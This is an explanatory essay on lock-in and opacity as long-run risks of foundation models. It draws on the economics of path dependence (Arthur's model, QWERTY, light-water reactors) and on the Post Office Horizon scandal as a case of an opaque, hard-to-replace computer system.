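# Lock-in and Opacity in Foundation Models as Long-Run Risks to Society

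## What lock-in and opacity mean

Researchers associate lock-in and opacity with foundation models, the large AI models on which companies build chatbots, search engines, coding tools and other products. Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier, technology or practice is so difficult or expensive that people stay even when they would prefer an alternative. Opacity means that outsiders cannot learn how a developer made a model, how the model works or how people use it. The long-run worry is that the two together may keep a society committed to a bad choice of technology for years, because switching is hard and few people are in a position to notice that the choice is bad.

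### From chips to users

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Most of the training needs no human labelling. The developer hides a word in a sentence, the model predicts it, and software adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The word "foundation" indicates that the model is unfinished and that someone still has to turn it into a product.

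The supply chain starts well before the model. SUERF's *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a brief from a European network of finance researchers, divides it into five layers, beginning with specialised chips and the cloud platforms, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, that rent out computing power. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides the hardware part further. Chip makers rely on suppliers of materials and equipment. Data-centre operators install the chips in racks of servers, which need electricity and network links, and cloud providers sell access to this infrastructure.

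Bommasani and colleagues describe five stages in the life of a foundation model: people create data, curators select from it, a developer trains the model, someone adapts it to a task, and someone deploys the finished system. One company may handle every stage, or a different organisation may handle each. A patient who receives a letter drafted by a hospital's software will seldom know which model produced it. Every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model. When a software firm chooses a model, it also commits its customers to that model.

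How much anyone further down the supply chain can do about this depends on how the model is released. People can use a closed model only through its supplier's service. With an open-weight model, others can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines, but the supplier usually doesn't release the training data.

### Where the pairing comes from

"Lock-in and opacity" is a category in a literature review, *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) collected 167 papers on risks and harms by following citations and searching databases, then sorted them into 14 categories, starting with keywords from the abstracts. Fifteen papers (9%) raised lock-in and opacity as risks to society, and 13 raised them as risks to individuals. The largest category, bias and social prejudice, had 71 papers.

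The category covers models that are hard to understand, replicate or modify, and the reviewers grouped five attributes under it. Ten papers concern a lack of replicability and transparency, four concern the difficulty of explaining what a model does, and two concern reliance on proprietary software. Benchmarking (comparing models on standard tests) and low technological readiness have one paper each. Some papers count under more than one attribute.

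On these numbers, the category is mostly about opacity. Reliance on proprietary software is the only attribute close to what economists mean by lock-in, and only one paper appears both there and under missing transparency. The reviewers filed monopolisation elsewhere, among systemic social and economic risks. The 9% figure reflects what authors had chosen to stress by October 2023, not how serious the problem is. That was less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when few organisations had built much that they would later need to move. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues caution that a topic with few papers may still matter to the field, even if it isn't most authors' main subject. Treating lock-in and opacity together therefore needs a separate argument, which depends on what exactly people find hard to leave.

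### Supplier, technology, practice and plant

The most familiar kind of lock-in is to a supplier. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace it to network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, and to switching costs, which are everything a user must spend or give up to move to an alternative, including the cost of retraining people. When rival products are incompatible, both bind customers to a vendor and give the vendor market power over them after the sale. In a 1997 internal memo for Bill Gates, the Microsoft manager Aaron Contorer wrote that programmers had built the Windows programming interface so deeply into their applications that customers faced a "huge switching cost", and that they put up with buggy drivers and other failings rather than switch.

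Lock-in does not always leave customers worse off. Vendors know what a locked-in customer is worth, so they compete for customers beforehand with introductory offers and price wars. According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, this competition can adequately replace ordinary competition and can even be fiercer. The early discounts offset some of the later cost. But buyers can bargain well only over costs they foresee, and costs are hard to foresee when the seller keeps the product's workings private.

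A buyer can also change suppliers and still be tied to the same technology. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues noted how much language research relied on Google's BERT, and called the choice of that model somewhat arbitrary. Newer models from several companies have since replaced it in most of that work, but they also use the transformer, the network design BERT is built on. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes how a dominant design becomes part of industry standards, university courses and research priorities, and biases engineers and officials towards similar technology. One cause is that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

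Work practices can outlast both the supplier and the technology. Suppose a hospital's doctors stop writing discharge letters and check machine-written drafts instead. The hospital can replace the model, or the whole type of model, without anyone going back to writing, and after some years the younger doctors may never have learned how. Even if the hospital ended its contract with the AI company, going back would still mean training doctors and changing staffing levels and job descriptions.

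Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, argue that AI is becoming infrastructure itself, though people usually see it as a tool for improving infrastructure such as transport and energy systems. They take four features of infrastructure from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and find each of them in AI. AI sits inside other systems, such as map software. Users do not notice it while it works, a quality Star calls "transparency", which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in debates about AI companies. They do notice it when it breaks. AI also grows on top of older systems, as the early internet ran over telephone lines, and so takes on their limits.

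Robbins and van Wynsberghe argue that if AI is infrastructure, it can produce something like carbon lock-in, in which past investments, institutions and habits constrain a society's ability to cut emissions. They compare it to a coal power station, which is expensive to build but cheap to run, so once it is built there are strong economic and political reasons to keep it. They extend the idea from carbon to everything physical that AI requires: mining and manufacture, the networks that carry data, the electricity for training and running models, and the disposal of old equipment. Even work on AI's ethical problems adds to the environmental effects, because some methods of explaining a model's output involve training another model. They conclude that society should establish what these effects are before it depends on the system.

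The argument is conceptual, and the coal comparison fits some of the physical infrastructure better than the rest. Operators replace AI chips every few years, so the chips alone will not lock anyone in for decades. Buildings, power lines and gas connections last much longer. An oil and gas expert told Schön and colleagues that the first data centres were already seeking direct gas connections, which could make them major buyers of fossil fuel, though this is one remark from a study with six interviews. Infrastructure lock-in also differs from supplier lock-in because the same building can run any company's model. A country could have strong competition among AI developers and still be committed to the power stations. This kind of lock-in is easy to overlook. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues summarise the argument in their discussion of environmental harm, but their count includes no lock-in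 paper at the environmental level.

### Undisclosed, closed to inspection, unexplained

Schön and colleagues distinguish strategic opacity, in which companies deliberately withhold information, from inherent opacity, which comes from the complexity of the models. Strategic opacity is worth dividing further into withholding facts and refusing inspections, because the two have different remedies.

Developers often do not disclose what data they trained on, how they designed the model or how much energy they used, commonly citing intellectual property. The oil and gas expert who was interviewed complained that outsiders can find little besides promotional videos and occasional interview-based reports to tell them which AI the industry really uses. A law or a contract could quickly make much of this information available, since the companies already have it.

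Outsiders must examine a model to check its developer's published description of it, and the owner of a closed model decides who may do so and how far. Bommasani and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not released GPT-3 and let only a limited pool of people use it, through a programming interface. They saw this restriction as reversing a decade in which publishing code and datasets had become normal. Researchers who have only this access can send in text and read the output, but they cannot inspect the parameters or alter them to find the cause of a fault. Releasing the weights lets outsiders inspect the parameters but does not reveal the training data.

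Full access would not answer every question either. A foundation model's abilities emerge during training rather than being written by its developers, and some are unexpected. GPT-3, for example, could perform a new task from a description in the prompt, which nobody had specifically trained it to do or expected. A researcher with all the parameters, or even the developer, may be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer. Only research can reduce this part of the problem, because a disclosure rule cannot make a company provide an explanation it does not have.

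### How opacity and lock-in reinforce each other

Suppose a hospital uses a closed model to draft discharge letters. It reaches the model through a cloud service, which a software firm has connected to the patient records. After two years, a rival model appears that would save the hospital £100,000 a year. The hospital plans three years ahead, so it values the switch at £300,000, before the £150,000 cost of rebuilding the connections and retraining staff.

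The rest of the switching cost is testing, which the hospital needs because the models are opaque. The staff have learned by trial where the present model fails; perhaps it drops a dose when two medicine lists conflict. They cannot find out from documents whether the rival has the same weakness, because neither developer publishes its training data or lets the hospital's testers examine its model's internals. The hospital would have to spend £250,000 to run hundreds of old cases through the rival and have doctors read the results. This brings the total to £400,000, so the hospital keeps its present model, although it would prefer the rival.

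If both developers documented their data and allowed independent testing, and hospitals could share the results, testing might cost £100,000. The total switching cost would then fall to £250,000, and the hospital would move. The switching cost also limits how much the present supplier can raise its price. If switching cost £400,000, the supplier could charge about £33,000 a year more before the hospital would save money by leaving. Schön and colleagues argue more generally that opacity makes users depend more on a system's original developer to interpret and modify it, which strengthens the developers that already dominate.

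Lock-in, in turn, weakens the pressure on suppliers to disclose. After a run of odd letters, the hospital asks its supplier what the training data contained. An honest answer may harm the supplier's business. Schön and colleagues list regulation, a consumer backlash and a competitive disadvantage as possible consequences of disclosing environmental data, and disclosing training data carries similar risks. Fear of losing a customer would ordinarily push the supplier to answer, but moving would cost the hospital £400,000, so it cannot credibly threaten to leave. The hospital's best chance to insist on disclosure came before it signed, when developers were competing for its business, but that was also when it knew least about what to ask.

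The argument so far rests on reasoning about incentives. Schön and colleagues support their claim about dependence by citing earlier literature, including a review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that counted papers and did not test the mechanism. Lock-in and opacity can also occur separately. Microsoft documented much of its Windows interface so that programmers would use it, and their use of it made Windows hard to leave. A person who tries a free chatbot for an afternoon knows almost nothing about the model but can easily stop using it. Even for the hospital, disclosure would not reduce the £150,000 cost of connections and retraining.

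### Dependence without lock-in

Evidence of dependence does not prove lock-in, though people often treat it as proof. A user depends on a service if its sudden loss would do serious harm. Robbins and van Wynsberghe mention that many businesses in Ghana could not function during the 2021 Facebook outage. This shows that the businesses were dependent, but to establish lock-in we would also need to know how much it would have cost them to move elsewhere at their own pace, and whether they wanted to. A hospital that keeps two interchangeable models ready for use depends on AI but can still drop either supplier. A large market share does not prove lock-in either, since customers may stay because the product is the best they can get.

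Writers also differ over how high the cost of leaving must be for a situation to count as lock-in. Schön and colleagues use "lock-in" only when an earlier choice makes the alternatives effectively unattainable, and "path dependency" when past decisions make some later choices more expensive. By that definition the invented hospital is not locked in, because it could leave for £400,000. The broader definition, under which people stay although they would rather go, includes the hospital but doesn't specify how long lock-in must last. The hospital's lock-in might end if a cheaper way of testing appeared. Robbins and van Wynsberghe consider lock-in over decades, and some philosophers fear value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one set of values across a society or the world. An estimate of switching costs like the hospital's supports a claim about the next contract, but claims about decades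 need evidence of what would keep those costs high.

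## How keyboards and nuclear reactors became hard to displace

Some technologies stay dominant long after the people who chose them have retired. Economists usually begin their explanation with increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This happens partly because engineers learn from the machines already in service and build better ones, and partly because of network effects. The reference entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects with use the same gauge. If two technologies with increasing returns compete, a small early lead can grow, and the winner may depend on who happened to choose first. Path dependence is the general term for cases where an outcome depends on the order of earlier events.

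### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. In the model, people use an obsolete machine until it breaks. They must then immediately replace it with technology A or technology B, and they keep whichever they choose. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and all of them know exactly what both technologies offer at the time of purchase. Because the machines break at unpredictable times, the next buyer is equally likely to be of either type.

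What a buyer gets from a technology is a personal value plus an amount that grows with the number of earlier adopters. Take a buyer who prefers A. Let a be the value this buyer puts on A, b the value of B, and r the amount that each earlier adoption adds. If nA people have already adopted A and nB have adopted B, then A is worth a + r × nA and B is worth b + r × nB. The buyer goes against their own preference and chooses B when

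b + r × nB > a + r × nA, or, rearranged, nB − nA > (a − b) / r.

The left-hand side is B's lead, and the buyer's choice depends on that lead, not on the size of the market. If the buyer values A at 10 and B at 8, and each earlier adoption adds 0.1, the buyer switches to B once its lead exceeds 2 divided by 0.1, or 20. With 29 adopters of A and 50 of B, A is worth 12.9 and B 13, so the buyer takes B.

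Suppose the other half of the buyers value B at 10 and A at 8, so they switch to A once A leads by more than 20. Until one technology is that far ahead, all buyers follow their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one at random with each purchase. Eventually, one technology gets 21 ahead by chance. From then on, both types of buyer choose the leader, and each purchase adds to its lead. Reaching this point takes 441 purchases on average, if buyers who find the two technologies equally good follow their own taste.

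If A and B start with the same number of adopters, each is equally likely to win. If B starts with ten more than A, its chance of winning rises to 74%. The strength of buyers' preferences also matters. If those who prefer B value it at only 9 and A at 8, they will choose A once it leads by more than 10 adopters. In that case, A wins about two-thirds of the time when both start equal.

This happens only under increasing returns. If adoption makes no difference to the payoffs, buyers follow their own tastes and the market splits evenly. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites, buyers drift towards whichever technology is behind, and the split is again even. In both cases, the order in which buyers arrive stops mattering as the market grows. Under increasing returns, that order determines which technology wins, so even an observer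 who knew every buyer's preferences could not predict the winner.

The winner need not be a bad choice. In the mirror-image example, a victory for B disappoints the people who prefer A as much as a victory for A disappoints the others. Arthur gets a harmful result by letting the two technologies improve at different rates. Suppose everybody values A at 10 and B at 8, but each adoption adds 0.1 to A and would add 0.2 to B. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after. After 100 purchases, A is worth 20. Had those 100 people bought B, it would be worth 28. But the next buyer is comparing 20 with 8, so a subsidy for B would have to exceed 12 to change the decision. A much smaller subsidy would have worked at the beginning.

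Several simplifications may make lock-in easier in the model than in reality. Buyers cannot wait, and they ignore what later buyers will do. Nobody owns either technology, an assumption that Arthur notes does not fit patented and proprietary methods. An owner of B who foresaw the 28 could sell the first copies at a loss and recover the money later, as in the competition for customers that *Coordination and Lock-In* describes. But expectations can also make lock-in easier. Arthur thinks that when people choose between rival standards, a belief that one of them will prevail can make it prevail, even if there is little basis for the belief.

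### How typists and typewriters settled on QWERTY

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) supplied the example that made the theory famous. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its metal typebars struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, and tended to jam when the typist hit keys in quick succession. After a jam, every stroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keyboard, which was originally alphabetical, to reduce the jams. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took on manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics made the last changes, including moving the R so that a salesman could type "TYPE WRITER" from a single row.

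QWERTY's position was weak for years afterwards. The machine cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and at the start of the 1880s there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the country. By then rival inventors had found ways around the jamming. Some of their machines had no typebars, so manufacturers could arrange the keys as they liked. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer came with a layout called the "Ideal", and the ten letters in its main row are enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the leading makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

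David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which typists learned from the start on Remington's QWERTY layout. A typewriter was now worth little to an office without a typist who knew its keyboard. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, more people had reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy those machines. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn them, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Employers had less reason to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

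David names these causes technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and the "quasi-irreversibility" of investment, and concludes that they drove the industry to standardise too early "on the wrong system". His evidence that it was the wrong system is a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, whose users held most of the world's speed-typing records. David reports that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining a group of typists within their first ten days back at full-time work. He also quotes an Apple advertisement that promised 20–40% faster typing.

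### Did a better keyboard lose?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the records of typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. Their finding is consistent with much of David's history, since offices, typists and manufacturers could have converged on QWERTY as he describes without anyone losing much.

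The Navy figure is also hard to reconcile with how employers behaved. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a firm would lose money only on typists who left within about two weeks. Fear of losing trained staff explains why firms avoid training that takes years to pay off, but it hardly explains why they would avoid training that pays off in days. Typists who were paid by the page could also have bought the training themselves and kept the whole gain. By the 1980s the hardware was no obstacle either, since the Apple IIc had a switch that converted its keyboard to Dvorak's layout, yet David doubted that many people would use it. Some typists may never have heard of the Navy's results, but forty years is a long time for such a large gain to go unnoticed, so it seems more likely that the true gain was small.

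Despite the criticism, the online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still gives QWERTY as a case in which the market locked in an inferior technology. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that the layout was an efficient design, not an accident of history. Neither side can show that QWERTY is the best possible keyboard, or close to it. As Arthur points out, 40 keys allow more arrangements than anyone could test, and nearly all the evidence concerns one rival layout.

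More broadly, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish harmless path dependence from remediable path dependence. Clocks are a harmless case, because people would tell the time equally well if the hands turned the other way. A fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral has hands that turn anticlockwise, and Arthur dates the disappearance of that convention to about 1550. Path dependence is remediable when a better option existed, somebody could have known it was better, and there was a practical way to reach it at an acceptable cost. It makes sense to say that the market failed only when all three conditions hold. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) similarly argues that, although everyone accepts that the past influences the future, the claim that it traps people in choices that no longer suit them needs separate evidence.

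Many real cases fall between the two. Arthur thinks the most common pattern, which the model leaves out, is that people adopt a technology for good reasons and conditions then change. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Nobody made an avoidable mistake in these cases, so they are not remediable in the strict sense, but the people who inherit the technology still have to live with its drawbacks. Choosing more carefully at the start would not have helped, so the best precaution would have been to keep the choice easy to reverse.

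### Testing for lock-in in the laboratory

Experiments with volunteers offer a rough substitute for rerunning the 1890s with a different keyboard in the lead. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) gave an inferior platform a head start to see whether people would get stuck on it. According to a summary from Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), eighty participants played in groups of four, in markets that lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform, in most cases the inferior one, was open for the first five rounds. In the remaining ten, participants chose freely between that platform and a new one.

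Each group had two types of member, much like buyers and sellers. Participants earned more when members of the other type joined their platform and less when they shared it with someone of their own type. In one version, all four members earned 9 points a round, after the access fee, if they met on the better platform and 7 if they met on the worse one. Anyone alone on either platform earned 1. A group on the worse platform could therefore gain 2 points each by moving together, but a member who moved alone would drop from 7 points to 1.

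The groups moved anyway, and none got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs. A higher access fee on the better platform slowed the move, but that platform still had 90% of the market after four rounds. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger existed more in theorists' minds than in real markets. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggested that economists should give up the theory except for languages, where switching really is difficult.

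That exception is important because participants in the experiment chose afresh in every round and had nothing to relearn, unlike people who change languages or keyboards. They could also see from the payoff tables which platform was better. The experiment shows that four people who know which platform is better for all of them can usually move to it, even from a bad start. In David's account, typists found it hard to switch because of the training they had already put in.

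The result is also more fragile than it first appeared. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students at a Norwegian business school, using the original software. With the original payoffs, they got nearly the same result. In other sessions, they raised only the payoff for being the sole member of one's type on the worse platform when both members of the other type were there, like a lone seller with two buyers. Under standard theory, raising this payoff should make no difference, because nobody receives it once a group has settled down. But in a version where it rose from 13 points to 24 before the fee, the better platform's share stayed below 30% in the last ten rounds.

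This was not lock-in either, as Heggedal and Helland say. Those groups never settled on the worse platform. In the final set of rounds, 27% of participants changed their choice from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland's other finding bears more directly on Hossain and Morgan's conclusion. Participants were less likely to choose the better platform later if the worse one had the head start. The difference was 9 percentage points under the original payoffs and 11 under the raised payoff, although the 9-point estimate is less certain. So a worse platform's head start can do some damage even where people are free to leave and eventually do.

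### The submarine reactor and the power station

In nuclear power, the head start came from a government. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers had other options, including heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and gas cooling combined with graphite. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate, despite being considered inferior to other technologies, mainly because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily.

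The Navy wanted reactors to drive submarines, so they had to be compact, which matters much less for a power station on land. But the money and experience that went into the naval programme also improved light-water technology in general, so it was well ahead of its rivals when electricity companies began to order reactors. In Arthur's terms, the Navy was an early buyer whose preferences differed from those of later buyers. In the mirror-image example, ten early orders raise a technology's chance of winning from 50% to 74%, and 21 guarantee that it wins. The same could happen with any technology that improves through use and has the military as its first large customer, including AI models.

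A later trade article, Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, supports Cowan's historical account. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. The article says that light water was not an obvious choice for wide commercial use and was chosen for reasons that had little to do with the technology.

The claim that light water is inferior is harder to defend, and Britain's experience counts against it. In the 1960s the British government chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over an American light-water design. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, notes that people have since called this one of the worst decisions any British government has made. If light water was inferior, a country that rejected it might have expected to do better.

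But increasing returns could also explain Britain's trouble. Builders of light-water reactors could learn from many plants in many countries, while Britain had to solve the problems of its own design largely alone. A good technology can perform badly under those conditions. Britain's experience is therefore equally consistent with light water being better from the beginning and with it becoming better because so many others were building it, and it provides no evidence about heavy water.

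Arthur met the same difficulty with cars. Petrol engines gained a small lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds enlarged the lead by switching to petrol. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional engine and cost no more in fuel. Arthur cites this as a sign that steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it, but advises caution about such engineering claims. The same caution applies to reactors, because the evidence that the Navy gave light water a head start is much stronger than the evidence that a better reactor lost.

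### When lock-in is real and harmful

The lock-in Arthur describes occurs only if increasing returns persist. Arthur notes that if a technology stops improving with use before it has displaced its rival, the two can share the market. Differences between users can have the same effect. Ring and mule cotton-spinning machines, for example, coexisted until the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades.

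Lock-in also requires that users be unable to leave, whether alone or together. Suppose 100 people use a network that is worth $20 to each of them. A rival network would be worth $28 to each if they all joined it, but only $8 to someone who joined alone, and moving costs each person $5. Each would gain $3 if they all moved together, but anyone who moved alone would lose $17, so nobody will go first. The problem disappears if the rival's owner can afford to pay the early movers, or if a government or standards body can set a date for everyone to switch. A group of four may manage to move together without help. Lock-in is therefore most likely where users are numerous and scattered, have invested heavily in learning the present system, and have nobody to organise a move.

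Lock-in is harmful now only if the gains from the alternative exceed the cost of switching to it. If moving cost each person 10 in the example, staying would be the right decision, even though everyone would have been better off starting on the other network. The notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* compare the switching cost with the present value of all future gains, so the answer depends on how far ahead people look. A gain of 2 a year adds up to less than a switching cost of 10 for someone who plans three years ahead, but to several times that cost for a society that will use the technology for thirty years. A decision that is sensible for each user can therefore be bad for society.

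The hardest thing to establish is how good the alternative would have been. A fair comparison requires a rival that received similar investment and use, and lock-in prevents anyone from observing one. Dvorak's keyboard is an easy case because a researcher can train a few dozen typists and time them, but learning how good gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors could have become would have required building them in large numbers for decades.

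## The Post Office Horizon computer system

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and the British Post Office introduced from 1999. The subpostmasters, who run most post office branches as self-employed contractors, could not check it the way someone could test the QWERTY layout, by timing a typist. They entered each sale and payment on a Horizon terminal. At regular intervals they counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's. If Horizon's total was higher, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office held the subpostmaster personally liable for it.

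Some of these shortfalls came from the software. In 2015 a subpostmaster entered a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch at Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen did not clear after the entry, so the subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

The Post Office treated many shortfalls as theft, fraud or false accounting. It could prosecute people without the police or state prosecutors, and it brought most of the Horizon cases itself. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, while The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Sir Wyn Williams,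 the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

### What the subpostmasters could not see

Subpostmasters could see their own entries and the balance that Horizon calculated from them. Fujitsu held the program code, the full transaction records and a log of known errors. Its engineers could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Nobody at the branch could tell whether a discrepancy came from such a change, a software fault, a mistake at the counter or theft by an assistant.

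Subpostmasters also could not easily learn that others had the same problem. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*, Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in north Wales, contacted the magazine about unexplained shortfalls in 2004, but it published nothing. Lee Castleton told it a similar story in 2008, and in 2009, when Horizon had been in use for about ten years, the magazine reported seven cases.

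The Post Office and Fujitsu knew much more. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, told the inquiry in January 2024 that people had known of bugs since the system was deployed. Williams was satisfied that senior and junior Post Office staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon was capable of errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Yet Computer Weekly reported that in 2015 the Post Office was still telling subpostmasters, MPs and journalists that the system was free of bugs. Convictions also helped protect Horizon's reputation. After a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra in 2010, the Post Office's head of criminal law wrote to colleagues that the result would stop others "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

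### The presumption that the computer was right

A change in the law made it harder for the accused to challenge Horizon. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence can show that the software may not have been working, the prosecution must prove that it was. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* dates the start of the Horizon prosecutions to 2000, the same year the change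 took effect.

A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove anything about Horizon, and the best evidence was in Fujitsu's error log. In Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, members of the House of Lords who want to change the law argue that a defendant is unlikely to have the necessary evidence without access to the computer system. The Ministry of Justice has instead emphasised deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which it blames for the miscarriages of justice.

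These explanations are compatible. If the prosecution and its supplier hold the only evidence defendants can use to challenge a computer, the rule is fair only when they hand that evidence over. Keeping section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. Prosecutors could have met its requirements with a statement from a Fujitsu employee, and a Fujitsu engineer did testify for the prosecution at Misra's trial. The defence would still have needed the error log to test the engineer's testimony.

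### How the 2019 judgment exposed the faults

The breakthrough came in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, brought by 555 former subpostmasters, according to Computer Weekly. By suing together, with money from a litigation funder, they could pay for help that none of them could have afforded alone, including an independent software expert. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the Known Error Log. Once the claimants had the log and thousands of Fujitsu's fault reports, their expert could compare the problems subpostmasters described with the faults Fujitsu's engineers had recorded.

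In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Courts began to quash convictions a year later, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

Obtaining the records was slow and expensive. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigns for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence. The later public inquiry sat for 226 days, and its participants received 274,604 documents, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025).

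This route also depends on someone having kept records. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks and also made errors. Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office at first had no information about Capture, and that campaigners gathered the details from people who came forward. The first Capture conviction was only just reaching the Court of Appeal in March 2026.

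### Why the Post Office still uses Horizon

Some of the difficulty of leaving Horizon goes back to 1996. Computer Weekly describes a six-month dispute that year over whether to buy an existing retail system or build a bespoke one. The Post Office chose a bespoke system, built on software from the company Escher. A member of the losing team had argued that an organisation that heavily modifies a system cannot cleanly install the supplier's later upgrades.

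Several attempts to replace or move Horizon failed. The Post Office abandoned a plan to divide the work among IBM, Atos, Accenture and other suppliers and, according to Computer Weekly, paid IBM millions of pounds after the cancellation. A plan to move the system to a new cloud provider also failed, at a cost of £31 million, as BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* reported. The Post Office then tried to build a replacement itself. The budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. The Post Office eventually dropped the project and offered outside suppliers contracts worth £492 million, as TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reported.

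Meanwhile, the Post Office kept paying Fujitsu. The contract was due to expire in 2023, but extensions to the end of March 2025 cost £95.6 million. The next year cost £40.8 million, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office Horizon scandal victims criticise £40M Fujitsu contract extension*, and the Post Office agreed to pay £41 million, before tax, for the year to March 2027. The total is about £177 million for four years. The Post Office awarded the 2021 extension without competition because, it said, only one supplier could provide the services.

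The £177 million paid for services that the Post Office would have had to buy from someone, and it leaves out the money lost on failed replacements, so it does not measure the cost of lock-in. Poor management also explains some of the delay. In July 2024 Dan Walton, who ran Fujitsu's Post Office account, complained in a letter that the Post Office was seeking another extension instead of planning its exit. Fujitsu had an interest in putting that on record, but Computer Weekly's account of the in-house project also describes a limited understanding of modern software development. A more capable customer might have replaced Horizon sooner and for less money.

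The Post Office signed a contract with Accenture in May 2026, and in August its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* announced agreements with OneView Commerce, for a new till system, and with Escher, for one component of it. By late 2026 the Post Office had agreed dates for a handover from Fujitsu in summer 2027, but it had no date for abandoning the Horizon technology. Fujitsu's current extension ends in March 2027, so the company will need to be paid for longer. A November headline from The Mirror, listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, put the further sum at £24.8 million.

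After the handover, Accenture will run Horizon while the new system is introduced in phases. The Post Office tender gave the operator an initial term of five years, to June 2031, with an option for two more. The Post Office may become dependent on Accenture. It had already given the company a £54 million contract for related services without a tender, and did not respond when a reporter asked about lock-in, according to The Stack's *Post Office skips tender to spend another 54m with Accenture*. The Post Office said it made that award because only Accenture could do the work while safely keeping the services running.

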